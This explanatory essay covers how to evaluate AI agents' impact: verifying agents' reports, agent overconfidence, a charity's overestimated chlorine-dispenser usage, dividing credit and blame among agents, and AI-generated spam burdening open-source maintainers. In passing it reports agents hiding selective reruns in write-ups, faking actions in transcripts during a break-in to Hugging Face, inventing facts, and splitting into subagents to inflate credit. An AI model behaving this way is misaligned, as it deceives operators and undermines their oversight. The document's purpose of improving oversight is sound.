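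When a database can show whether an agent's claim is true, nobody needs to guess from the wording of its report. Smyth and colleagues used a program to establish which files the agent had opened, so their AI judge only had to classify what the agent's report claimed about them. An operator can do the same by having the judge compare an agent's report with a list of facts that software has already checked.

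### Estimates of success

An agent can estimate how likely its result is to be correct without having checked it. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the accuracy of such estimates in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then showed each solution to another agent based on the same model and asked for the probability that it was correct. In a variant, they told the reviewing agent to look for bugs first.

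| Model | Tasks it solved | Average estimate after an ordinary review | Average estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% |

Looking for bugs sometimes exposed a fault that an ordinary review had missed. In one task, a programmer needed search results to include a new identifier, and the proposed solution failed. The ordinary reviewer had seen a plausible one-line change and estimated an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs had followed the data further, noticed that a later step would drop the identifier, and estimated 25%.

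But lower estimates are not necessarily more informative. The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by 11 percentage points for solutions that worked and 12 for those that didn't, so an operator could get the same benefit by subtracting about 12 points from every ordinary estimate. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points for working solutions and 16 for failed ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. The prompt may have helped those two models tell good work from bad, but with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Even with the prompt, all three models overestimated their success by at least 20 points. The more careful review also cost more, at 52 cents per task instead of 23.

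An operator who knows a model's past success rate can correct the model's average estimate, but the correction alone doesn't identify which solutions failed. A reviewer that gave every GPT solution a 35% chance of working would be right on average but wouldn't help the operator decide which ones to redo.

Asking several models may not help much either. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict, before any work began, whether a task would succeed, all three agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. Agreement among three agents is weaker evidence than agreement among three people who reached the same view independently.

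### Write-ups that leave things out

A report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. The research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model. It compared their results with those of a recent human method that neither model had seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain once its slower training is taken into account, and that Fable achieved no real improvement.

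Both agents repeated almost identical training runs, which gave them more chances of a lucky score. Fable's notes described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. If a method has no effect and its scores typically vary by about 1 point from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. An agent that reports only that run will appear to have found an improvement. A reader can't detect this from the write-up, so someone has to count the runs in the log.

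Both agents also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods had little effect or came from earlier work. Other researchers have found similar problems on a larger scale. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports integrity problems in 114 of 135 papers written by AI.

All of these studies tested coding, research or office tasks, where software or an expert can establish what happened. None tested whether an agent had improved anyone's life. The best evidence on checking for such improvements comes from a program run by people, whose staff did most of the work they reported but greatly overestimated its results.

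### Evidence Action's chlorine dispensers

Evidence Action, a charity that runs low-cost health programs, installs chlorine dispensers beside wells and springs in rural Africa. People turn a valve to release a dose of liquid chlorine into a container, fill it with water, and carry it home while the chlorine kills germs. In January 2022, GiveWell recommended a grant of about $65 million to maintain the program in Kenya and expand it in Uganda and Malawi. By the end of 2023, the program had about 53,000 dispensers, slightly more than planned.

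A dispenser helps only if people use it. The charity could not afford to visit every household near so many water points, so it checked a sample. Its staff chose some water points at random. Each had a "promoter", a local volunteer who kept the dispenser full and encouraged people to use it, and the staff asked the promoter to list the households that drew water there. They then visited some of the listed households and tested their drinking water by matching its color to a color wheel.

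Each of these choices had a practical reason. Evidence Action's *We're reducing our chlorine dispenser program in Kenya* explains that a full census would have been slow and expensive, and that color wheels cost about 80% less than digital meters. Outside survey firms cost more than the charity's own staff, and the charity didn't expect them to be more accurate. It wanted new figures every quarter so its managers could act on them.

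The figures showed that 56% of households with access had chlorinated water in 2023, compared with the 55% that GiveWell had projected. The charity's data also matched GiveWell's forecast that people in the new areas would use dispensers at about the same rate as people in the old ones. But the same method had produced both rates, so the forecast would have come true even if the method had exaggerated them equally.

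The first warning came from researchers who were testing whether chlorination reduces child deaths in Kenya. Some of the villages they studied were also in the charity's program. In March 2024, a comparison of the two datasets suggested that only a third as many people had chlorinated water as the charity's figures implied. The data came from partly different places and times, including the COVID pandemic, so the comparison couldn't show which figures were wrong.

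Evidence Action then had its staff carry out their usual monitoring in 69 Kenyan villages while outside surveyors tried to visit every household. The results lowered the charity's estimate of users in Kenya from 898,000 to 566,000, a fall of about 40%. (Erin Crossett, who leads GiveWell's water team, later gave the gap as about 60%.) The charity decided to phase out 56% of its Kenyan dispensers, partly because child deaths there had also fallen.

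The Kenyan survey shows that the promoters' incomplete lists were only part of the problem. The charity concluded that 11% more people had access to dispensers than the lists had implied, but that only 24% of households used them, not 44%. Even if none of the households missing from the lists chlorinated their water, use among the listed households would have been only about 27% (24% × 1.11). Something else, such as how the staff chose households from the lists or read the tests, must account for most of the gap between 27% and 44%.

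Nobody yet knew whether Uganda and Malawi had the same problem. GiveWell provisionally assumed that the number of users there was 25% lower than the charity's estimate, and paid for an independent survey. GiveWell's *Development Innovation Lab and Innovations for Poverty Action — Chlorine Coverage Surveys* describes the plan, which covered 160 villages and about 5,100 households at a cost of about $926,000. Outside surveyors would list every household in each village, then test a sample. They would also repeat the charity's usual procedure, starting with the promoters' lists, to help distinguish faults in the procedure from staff errors in carrying it out.

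According to Evidence Action's *Following the evidence, even when it's hard*, the survey found that about 70% fewer people had detectable chlorine in their water than the charity's monitoring had indicated. The charity had somewhat overestimated access to dispensers, but its larger error was overestimating use. Households with access used chlorine at only about a third of the rate it had measured. GiveWell had believed that 5 million people in the two countries were using the dispensers, but the true number was under 2 million.

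### Why the quality checks passed

Crossett said on GiveWell's podcast that five or six small biases had combined to roughly triple the apparent use. A manager might reasonably have tolerated any one of them, but small errors multiply. For example, six errors that each raise an estimate by 20% will triple it (1.2⁶ ≈ 3).

Many of the errors were in the same direction because the data collectors were close to the program. A promoter who spends months encouraging neighbors to use chlorine will probably think first of those who do. A staff member who hopes the program is working may read the color on the wheel as slightly stronger than it is. GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, stressed on the podcast that the cause was not fraud.

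The charity's supervisors phoned between 5% and 10% of the surveyed households, and its analysts examined GPS locations, times and unusual patterns of answers. These checks would have caught a surveyor who stayed at home and invented the visits. But a supervisor who phones households from the survey can't discover that other households are missing from it, and a GPS reading doesn't show whether someone matched a color correctly. Evidence Action concluded that it had "verified procedural quality rather than ensuring data reliability".

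Like the "message sent" checks in the kindness week, these checks could show that someone had followed the procedure, but not that it had helped anyone. An evaluator can test a proposed check by asking whether its result would be different if the project had failed completely.

The charity also had little reason to investigate low use while its monitoring showed high use, so it missed problems it might have been able to fix. It now estimates that about 30% of the dispensers in the independent survey had no chlorine in them. That explains only part of the low use, because some families didn't chlorinate their water even when the dispenser was full.

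### The decisions that followed

GiveWell estimated that renewing the grant in Uganda and Malawi would be about twice as cost-effective as its benchmark, well below the 8 times it required, and decided not to renew it. Evidence Action's own calculation put the cost of preventing the loss of one year of healthy life at $1,061 in Malawi and $618 in the better parts of Uganda, compared with a limit of $690. It is closing all of its roughly 16,200 dispensers in Malawi over 24 months and keeping about 9,800 in Uganda. Hundreds of thousands of people will lose dispensers they use.

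The charity now photographs test results, uses software to select households, and is considering regular checks by outsiders. *Podcast Episode 25* reports that all of GiveWell's recent safe-water grants include external surveys, and that GiveWell should have paid for independent checks earlier. The survey that changed GiveWell's mind cost about 1.4% as much as the grant.

Even an accurate survey of chlorinated water measures an outcome rather than impact, because some people would have treated their water anyway. GiveWell estimates that about 9% of people in the Ugandan program areas would do so without a dispenser. According to the charity's monitoring, 56% of Ugandan households with access had chlorinated water, which implied a gain of 47 percentage points. If the true rate was a third of that, or about 19%, the gain was only 10 points. The chlorination rate would then be 67% lower, but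 the impact would be 79% lower. This calculation is rough because the two rates come from different surveys, but whenever some of a result would have happened anyway, exaggerating the result exaggerates the impact by a larger proportion.

### A procedure for checking agents

An operator can combine the lessons from the agent studies with those from the dispensers. No one appears to have tested the whole procedure on agents that work on social problems, but each step addresses an error that someone has already made. For the benefits lottery, it would work as follows:

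1. Check the agent's claims against records it can't change. The county's database shows which applications arrived, and a log shows what the agent did.
2. Take the people to be surveyed from the full list of 400 applicants, which the operator closed before the draw. Don't use the agent's list of active users or the people who replied.
3. Have someone who did not do the work, and does not benefit from a good result, collect the outcomes.
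4. Before anyone grades the outcomes, remove the agent's summary and any sign of which people it served.
5. After the agent submits its report, choose a few cases at random and investigate them from the beginning.

The log should come from software the agent doesn't control, because agents can falsify records too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from that incident contained clear evidence of faked actions. Some of the agents had expected a grader to read their transcripts.

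A separate collector may still have a reason to please the agent's operator. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. In a trial published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less. A company that sells fundraising agents should likewise not be free to replace an evaluator who finds that the agents raise little new money.

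A grader who knows which people the agent helped may judge them more leniently, so the physicians in the Penda trial did not know which clinicians had used the tool. An AI grader should not know who produced the work either. In a small test by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT gave its own solutions an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. GPT's solutions were better on average, and Gemini also rated them above its own, so this is only weak evidence of favoritism. But hiding who produced the work takes almost no effort. Removing the agent's closing message probably helps too, since four of Advani's five judges did slightly better without it.

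Random audits can be small if the aim is to find out whether there is a problem. Suppose 9 of the 92 completions are false. An auditor who investigates 10 at random has about a 66% chance of finding at least one of them, and one who investigates 30 has about a 98% chance. The auditor has to look beyond the database, because the agent might have filled an application with invented answers. The auditor can phone the applicant and compare what they say with the form. The agent should ask people's permission for these calls when they sign up.

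The auditor should check both groups in the same way. If 24 of 30 sampled completions in the served group are valid, the best estimate is that about 74 of the group's 92 recorded completions are valid (92 × 0.80). If all 30 sampled from the waiting list are valid, the estimate for that group stays at 76, and the agent's apparent gain of 16 becomes a loss of about 2. A sample of 30 can't measure such a small difference precisely, but it is enough to show that the gain of 16 is unreliable. The auditor should also check some applications recorded as incomplete, because the records can miss valid completions too.

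### Whether agents should evaluate themselves at all

One could conclude that agents should do the work and leave all evaluation to others, because their own estimates tend to be too high. An agent that writes an optimistic estimate in its notes may also treat it as a fact the following week, as the Village's agents did with Heifer's supposed endorsement. And the agent's assessment can't mislead the operator if the operator never asks for it.

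But an agent has to make many decisions before an outside evaluator can report. GiveWell funded the survey in Uganda and Malawi in March and April 2025 and expected results in August. An agent that receives 400 requests a month would handle about 2,000 in that time, and it would need some basis for deciding whom to help and how. Evidence Action used its own staff for the same reason, since frequent data let it adjust the program as it went. Its mistake was using the same data to decide whether the whole program was worth the money.

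There is some evidence that an agent's estimates can help it choose between tasks. Before starting work, GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 were somewhat better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. They scored 0.62 and 0.64 on the 0.5-to-1 scale that Advani used for judges, with wide margins of error. Gemini's predictions were useless for choosing because it gave nearly every task close to a 100% chance of success. Estimates this weak can help an operator decide which of two similar tasks to try first, but not whether to fund a project for another year.

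The agent should make its own estimates for everyday choices, and an independent evaluator should produce the figures that other people will rely on. The operator can also use the evaluator's audits to correct the agent's estimates. If the agent estimates 80 completions a month and an audit finds that 60 are real, the operator can multiply later estimates by 0.75 until the next audit. This correction may not work elsewhere. When GiveWell adapted the Kenyan correction to Uganda and Malawi, it assumed a 25% shortfall, but the real one was about 70%. The operator should therefore repeat the audit whenever the agent moves to a new place, takes on a different kind of work or runs on a new model.

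The agent should record its estimates before the audit, and the evaluator shouldn't see them until the audit is over. The operator can then learn where the agent's errors are largest. An agent that overestimates every project by a third will still rank them correctly. It is more dangerous if the agent overestimates mainly the projects whose results it can't observe, because it will keep choosing them.

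## Sharing credit among several agents

An audit can confirm that a team of agents caused a result without showing which of them caused it. Suppose three agents cause 60 extra people to complete benefits applications. Agent A helps people fill in the form, B translates A's questions into Spanish, and C writes daily summaries that nobody uses. A alone would have helped 20 English speakers. B's translations let A help 40 Spanish speakers as well. B alone would have helped nobody, because it would have had nothing to translate.

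An agent's counterfactual impact is the team's result minus what the result would have been without that agent. For A this is 60 − 0 = 60, for B it is 60 − 20 = 40, and for C it is 60 − 60 = 0. Each figure is correct, but they add up to 100, although the team caused only 60 completions. The 40 Spanish speakers needed both A and B, so they are counted in both agents' totals.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides the 60 without counting anyone twice. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time, and credit each with what it adds when it arrives. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order. C adds nothing in any order, so only the order of A and B matters:

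| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A joins before B | 20 | 40 |
| B joins before A | 60 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 40 | 20 |

For a team of n agents, the formula is

Shapley value of agent i = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where S is any group of agents that excludes i, s is the size of that group, and v is what a group achieves. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

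Counterfactual impacts can also add up to less than the total. If two copies of A each have time for all 20 English speakers, removing either copy changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. Each has a Shapley value of 10, the average of the 20 completions it adds if it arrives first and the zero it adds if it arrives second. An operator who saw the two zeros and switched off both copies would lose all 20 completions. The operator should switch off one copy and then recalculate.

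### The dispute over Shapley values

Much of the debate about which figure to use happened on the Effective Altruism Forum, where charities and donors were already worried about claiming the same donations twice. In *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, Halstead (2018) defended counterfactual impact. If a donor, a pledge organization and a charity evaluator are each necessary for a $1 million donation, each has a counterfactual impact of $1 million. Their combined impact, compared with what would have happened if none of them had acted, is also $1 million. According to Halstead, the only mistake is to add the three individual figures.

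Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, accepts that the counterfactual is well defined but argues that it leads groups to make bad decisions. Agents' Shapley values always sum to the total value produced. Equivalent agents get equal credit, an agent that never adds anything gets none, and an agent's credit for separate projects is the sum of its credit for each. No other rule has all four properties. In Sempere's example, Newton and Leibniz are equivalent agents who invented calculus independently, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero but a Shapley value of half the total.

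Sempere also claims that people who maximize their own Shapley value will do more good together. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, while projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. Funding P together looks better to both of them, because each would have a counterfactual impact of 15, compared with 10 if one funded Q and the other funded R. But funding Q and R would produce 20 units in total, 5 more than funding P.

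Whether the Shapley value gives Alice better advice depends on whether Bob can still change his mind. The table shows her options once his choice is fixed:

| Bob has chosen | Alice chooses | Total good | Alice's counterfactual impact | Alice's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | P | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| P | Q | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| R | P | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| R | Q | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Alice chooses the better option in both cases if she maximizes her counterfactual impact. If she maximizes her Shapley value instead, she chooses the worse one when Bob has already paid for P, because she would leave his project unfinished to avoid sharing the credit. A defender of the Shapley value could argue that Bob is no longer a player once he has paid, but Alice would then be the only player, and her Shapley value would equal her counterfactual impact and give her no additional guidance.

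If neither has decided, Alice and Bob should compare 15 with 20 and agree on Q and R. Halstead pointed out in the comments that getting Bob to switch would have a counterfactual impact of 5. Agents that share a chat can often settle this with one message.

Halstead's other example in the comments is a $2 action that makes the difference between failure and success for a huge joint project with $1 billion in benefits. Someone who took a billionth of the credit would value the action at $1 and refuse to pay. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) had made a similar argument in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*. He rejected the "share-of-the-total" view and held that people should judge an act by the difference it makes. He added that an act that makes no difference alone can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. If ten agents independently publish the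 same stolen file, none can excuse itself by saying that the other nine would have done it anyway.

*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* (Manheim, 2023) uses COVID-19 vaccines to argue for cooperation among funders. Suppose three teams each have an independent 50% chance of developing a vaccine. Each team has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed, so their counterfactual values add up to 37.5% of the value of a vaccine, although the chance of getting at least one is 87.5%. Manheim worries that all three funders might decline to fund a team because of the 12.5% figure. He criticizes GiveWell's adjustment for displacement on the same grounds, arguing that funders with a common goal should plan together.

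A commenter replied that the 12.5% is correct only if the other two teams are certain to go ahead, and suggested giving a vaccine a value of 8 and each attempt a cost of 2:

| Teams that try | Chance of at least one success | Expected value | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 7 | 6 | 1 |

If each team assumes that the others will try, it expects to add 0.125 × 8 = 1 at a cost of 2, so all three drop out and the net value is 0. If each goes by its Shapley value, its net share is 7 ÷ 3 − 2 = 0.33, so all three try and the net value is 1. If they agree that only one or two will try, the net value is 2. Deciding by Shapley value is therefore better than deciding by counterfactuals based on a wrong guess about the others, but worse than deciding jointly.

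Another commenter argued that Shapley values are only for assigning credit. Manheim eventually agreed, writing "You're right that Shapley values are the wrong tool", and edited the post. But Manheim still objected that telling people to estimate counterfactuals better doesn't explain how they should cooperate. That objection is fair, and Sempere gives a good example of the problem. Suppose saving one life requires four organizations to spend $5,000 each. Each can truthfully report a cost of $5,000 per life, but together they spend $20,000. If $20,000 would save two lives elsewhere, all four should leave, although none should leave alone if the others stay. They can see this only by dividing the team's impact by the team's cost.

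### What a Shapley value depends on

An agent deciding what to do next should therefore use counterfactual impact, or the team's total if the others can still change their plans. Dividing credit is a separate task, which comes up when an operator wants to split a training reward or a payment among agents from different companies, for example. The shares then have to add up to the total, so counterfactual impacts won't work.

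Shapley values do add up to the total impact, but they depend on who counts as a separate party. In one of Sempere's invented examples, an Indian state vaccinates 3 million people, and a nonprofit spends $100,000 on reminders that bring in another 500,000. If the state counts as one party, the nonprofit's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations. If the state counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the nonprofit's value falls to about 45,000. Its cost per vaccination rises from $0.40 to $2.20, although the same people received the same vaccines.

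AI agents could exploit this more easily than governments can, because many of them can create subagents. If A and B are both indispensable, each gets half the credit. If A divides its work between two indispensable subagents, the subagents together get two-thirds. An operator who assigns credit by Shapley value should fix the list of parties before the work starts and count an agent and its subagents as one party.

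### The Global Innovation Fund's claims

The Global Innovation Fund, a London nonprofit, makes grants and investments in early-stage ideas for reducing poverty. *GIF’s impact statements* (Global Innovation Fund, 2023) estimates that five of the fund's investments produced $1.68 billion in net benefits and credits the fund with $582 million. The fund divided credit for the benefits among the investors present when it first invested, in proportion to how much each put in, and gave no credit to later investors.

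The Fund acknowledges that if later investors used the same rule, the claims could add up to more than 100%, but says this is "not a problem". It compares its investments to the rescue of the swimmer Anita Álvarez, whose coach pulled her from a pool in 2022. People still gave the coach credit, even though someone had already saved Álvarez in 2021.

The comparison is right about cause and effect, since the swimmer needed both rescues. But if each rescue had cost $1,000, two reports of "one life saved for $1,000" would suggest that $2,000 saved two people, when it saved only one.

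This matters because the Fund also claimed that its portfolio was about three times as cost-effective as mosquito nets. In a forum discussion that Jonathan started about this claim, a commenter imagined an organization that raises money in three rounds. One funder gives $1 million, another gives $2 million and a third gives $4 million, each providing half of its round. The three rounds raise $14 million and produce 14 million units of impact, or one unit per dollar. Under the Fund's rule, each of these three funders claims 7 million units, so the one that gave $1 million reports 7 units per dollar. If the funders who supplied the other halves do the same, the claims add up to 42 million units.

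The commenter was responding to the Fund's chief economist, who had argued that its ventures might well fail without the early money, so it was "defensible" to assume they would otherwise have no impact. That could justify crediting the first funder with a large counterfactual impact. But the Fund would then have to apply the displacement correction, subtracting the good that later funders would have done elsewhere. Jonathan made this and other corrections with invented but plausible figures, and the Fund's advantage over nets fell from 3 times to about 1.3 times. The result depends heavily on those figures, so it doesn't show that the Fund is better or worse than nets.

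The Fund kept a similar rule in *Prospective Impact for 2023 Impact Report* (2024), where it based its share of ten years of impact on its share of the funding when it invested. Its latest announcement, *Introducing our 2025 Impact Report* (2026), reports that "GIF-backed innovations" reached 138 million people. This wording is clear because it doesn't imply that the Fund reached them alone.

Impact Frontiers' *Implementation Guide* (2025), a draft standard for investors, recommends this kind of wording. Some investors had told the group that the number of people "reached", added up across all their reports, would exceed the world's population. The guide advises investors to report the total first, to give their own share only alongside that total, and to use "attribution" only when they claim to have caused the result.

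Its worked example is a fund that owns 60% of a pharmacy chain with 120,000 patients. The fund's share by ownership is 72,000 patients. Its attributable share excludes the 20,000 patients the chain already had, leaving 100,000. The fund's 60% of those is 60,000, and assuming that half of them would have gained access without the fund reduces the share to 30,000. Only the 30,000 is an estimate of what the fund changed, and it still partly reflects how credit was divided, because the 60% measures ownership rather than influence.

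### Difference rewards and blame

Engineers who train teams of agents have to divide credit too. If every agent receives the team's score as its reward, C gets 60 for its useless summaries and has no reason to change. A difference reward gives each agent the team's score minus the score without that agent:

difference reward of agent i = G(team) − G(team without i).

A receives 60, B receives 40 and C receives nothing, the same as their counterfactual impacts. Agent i cannot change the second term, so it can raise its reward only by raising the team's score. COMA, a well-known learning method, uses a similar idea. According to *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), it isolates the effect of each agent's action with a "counterfactual baseline".

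A difference reward usually assumes that the other agents would have behaved the same way without the agent being evaluated, which is convenient in a simulator but often false outside one. Halstead warns against this assumption and recommends asking what the others would have done instead. If A had been missing, B might have stopped translating and helped 15 people with the form. A's counterfactual impact would then be 45 people helped instead of 60.

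When a team does badly, an operator may want to divide the blame among its agents. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) measures blame as a share of the gap between the team's score and the best score it could have achieved. The paper proves that using Shapley values to divide this gap can increase an agent's blame when the agent does something that helps the team.

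In an invented example, one agent drafts applications carelessly, and a second agent either checks each draft or submits it at once. Checking catches mistakes but takes time. The team gets 40 applications approved if the second agent submits the drafts unchecked, and 50 if it checks them. With a careful writer, the team would get 100 approved without checking and 70 with it.

| | Careless drafts, unchecked | Careless drafts, checked |
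|---|---|---|
| Applications approved | 40 | 50 |
| Gap from the best possible score of 100 | 60 | 50 |
| Checker's blame by Shapley value | 5 | 15 |
| Checker's blame by marginal contribution | 10 | 0 |
| Writer's blame by Shapley value | 55 | 35 |
| Writer's blame by marginal contribution | 60 | 20 |

An agent's blame by marginal contribution is what the team would gain if that agent alone changed its behavior. The Shapley value averages this with what the team would gain from correcting the agent once the other had been corrected. Once the writer is careful, checking reduces the team's approvals by 30, so a checker that checks gets a blame of (0 + 30) ÷ 2 = 15. An operator who trained the checker to minimize its Shapley blame would teach it to submit bad drafts.

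Marginal contribution gives the checker the right incentive, but the blame it assigns to the two agents totals 70 when the gap is 60, and 20 when the gap is 50. Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that no rule can always divide the whole gap, treat equivalent agents equally, excuse agents that made no difference and never punish an improvement. They confirmed the problem in a simulation in which a second agent could override the first agent's moves but incurred a penalty for doing so. Responding best to the first agent's actual behavior minimized the second agent's blame under marginal contribution, but not under the Shapley value.

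Despite the proof, Shapley values can still train agents well. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes a training method based on them. It beat single-agent methods by 23.7% and other multi-agent methods by 14.1% on average across four sets of question-answering and web-research tasks. Unlike a fundraiser, those tasks have answers that a program can score.

### Finding the agent that failed

Teams of language-model agents produce long transcripts, and researchers have tested whether a model can read one and find the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a test in which a model reads the record of a failed task and names the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error. Models were better at naming the agent when they saw the whole record at once, and better at finding the step when they read it in stages.

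Recent models still make many mistakes on this test. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Claude Opus 5 named the correct agent most often, in 67% of short records (averaging 9 steps) and 82% of longer ones (averaging 29). It found the right step in only 51% of the short records and 36% of the long ones. Judging from the percentages, there were about 63 short records and 28 long ones, so the 82% could easily have been anywhere from 64% to 92%.

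More elaborate methods have not solved the problem. *FALAT* (2026) searches the record in a structured way, and at best found the right step in 46% of automatically generated records and 29% of hand-crafted ones. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) filters out irrelevant details first, and reports 72% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible and 50% in identifying the step. *ReCast* (2026) uses a wider set of tests, on which recent models reading step by step found the source of the failure only 11% to 32% of the time.

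The models may have more of the necessary information than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen 7B, a small open model. The classifier found the right step in 48% of the short records, compared with 14% for the best prompt. Unlike the prompted model, however, the classifier had been trained on failures with known causes.

An operator can use such a verdict to decide where to look first. If the task can run again, the operator should correct the suspected step and see whether the team now succeeds, because that checks the cause directly. The operator shouldn't remove an agent based only on the model's verdict, since even Opus 5 identified the wrong agent in about a third of the short records. These tests also assume that one step caused the failure, but in the AI Village's poverty project, several agents repeated and enlarged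 the false claim about Heifer, so the failure had no single cause.

### Reporting a team's results

Since nobody can rerun a month in a real county without agent B, the operator could use a lottery to estimate what each agent adds with and without the other. It would randomly divide 400 applicants into four groups of 100, which would get no help, help from A alone, help from B alone, or help from both. These groups are half as large as in the earlier lottery, so the standard error of a comparison between two of them rises from about 5 percentage points to 7.

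An exact Shapley value is impractical to calculate for a large team because it requires a result for every combination of agents. Three agents have 8 combinations, and the 27 agents now in the AI Village have about 134 million. Researchers can estimate the value from a random sample of combinations, but each one still requires its own comparison. Calculating the marginal contributions requires results for only the full team, no team, and the team without each agent in turn, or 29 groups for the Village. Even that is too many for most projects, so an operator might test only the agents it is considering removing.

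The report should begin with the team's impact, because that figure doesn't depend on how anyone divides the credit. It can then give each agent's marginal contribution, with a warning not to add them:

| | Extra completed applications |
|---|---|
| **Team impact** | **60** |
| Lost if only A had been absent | 60 |
| Lost if only B had been absent | 40 |
| Lost if only C had been absent | 0 |

If two agents could replace each other, the report should also include what the team would lose if both were absent. A marginal contribution can be negative, as o3's may have been when the other agents wasted hours on a contact list it had invented. If a contract or a funder requires shares that add up to the total, the operator can put Shapley values in a separate table, labeled as a division of credit, and list the parties included in the calculation. The report should also list agents and funders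 outside the team, since the county's annual report may include the same 60 completions.

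## From an estimate to a decision

The benefits lottery gave an estimated effect of 8 percentage points (standard error 4.9), or 16 extra completions among the 200 people served. The operator now has to decide whether to continue the service, change it or stop. That depends on what the service costs, how reliable the estimate is, and what else the money could fund.

### The full cost

Suppose a month of the service costs $400. Computing costs $40, nine hours of the operator's staff time cost $270, and county caseworkers spend three hours, worth $90, answering the agent's questions. The agent's own records might include only the $40. The caseworkers' time belongs in the total even though the operator doesn't pay for it, because they would otherwise have spent it on other applicants.

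The cost per completion is $4.35 if the agent counts all 92 completions, but $25 if it counts only the 16 it is estimated to have caused, based on the lottery.

Running costs can easily exceed the benefits of a small project. In the AI Village's 2025 fundraiser, four agents worked about 60 hours each and raised $1,984, or $8.27 per agent-hour. If half of that money would not have been donated otherwise, the agents added about $4 in donations per agent-hour. The fundraiser lost money if computing and the organizers' help cost more than that.

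The easiest cost for an agent to overlook is the time of people who never asked to hear from it. If 10,000 strangers each spend 30 seconds reading an email, they lose about 83 hours in total. That time is worth $2,500 at the caseworkers' rate of $30 an hour, however little the agent spent on sending the email.

### The burden on open-source maintainers

The best data on this burden come from open-source software. Anyone can propose a change to a project by submitting a "pull request", which a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to review. For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. They found 1,786 up to the end of July 2026. The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 342 in May 2026. Maintainers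 accepted only 11 of the 1,786 (0.6%), and the senders disclosed their use of AI upfront in 13.9% of cases.

The acceptance rate is low partly by definition, since maintainers seldom call work they like "slop". The total is a lower bound, because all of these pull requests came from 76 projects, and many other projects may receive similar ones without marking them.

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined all pull requests to 294 projects except those from accounts marked as bots. It found 6.8% more pull requests in 2025 than projected from the 2023 and 2024 trend, or about 520 extra a week. The acceptance rate for people who contributed only once was 18% lower than projected. But these people sent only about 25 of the extra 520, and the overall acceptance rate was 1% lower than projected. The study had no comparison group, so something else that changed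 in 2025 may explain part of the increase.

Maintainers' estimates are higher. In a Linux Foundation survey, 234 contributors and maintainers estimated that about a quarter of pull requests were "low quality or AI-generated" (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). That category includes good work done with AI, so the estimate overstates the share that wastes maintainers' time.

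Security reports take longer to check than most pull requests. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation said each report takes two to eight unbudgeted hours. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports it received in 2025 were legitimate.

The reports have since become more accurate, but the work has not decreased. By April 2026, 15% to 16% of reports described a real vulnerability, but reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025 (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). In May, Stenberg wrote that he was spending almost all his days on them and that his wife had, for the first time, voiced concern about his hours (2026, *The pressure*). In October, curl received about 10 new reports a day for several days (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*).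 A well-documented flaw needs careful study, whereas a maintainer can dismiss an invented one fairly quickly.

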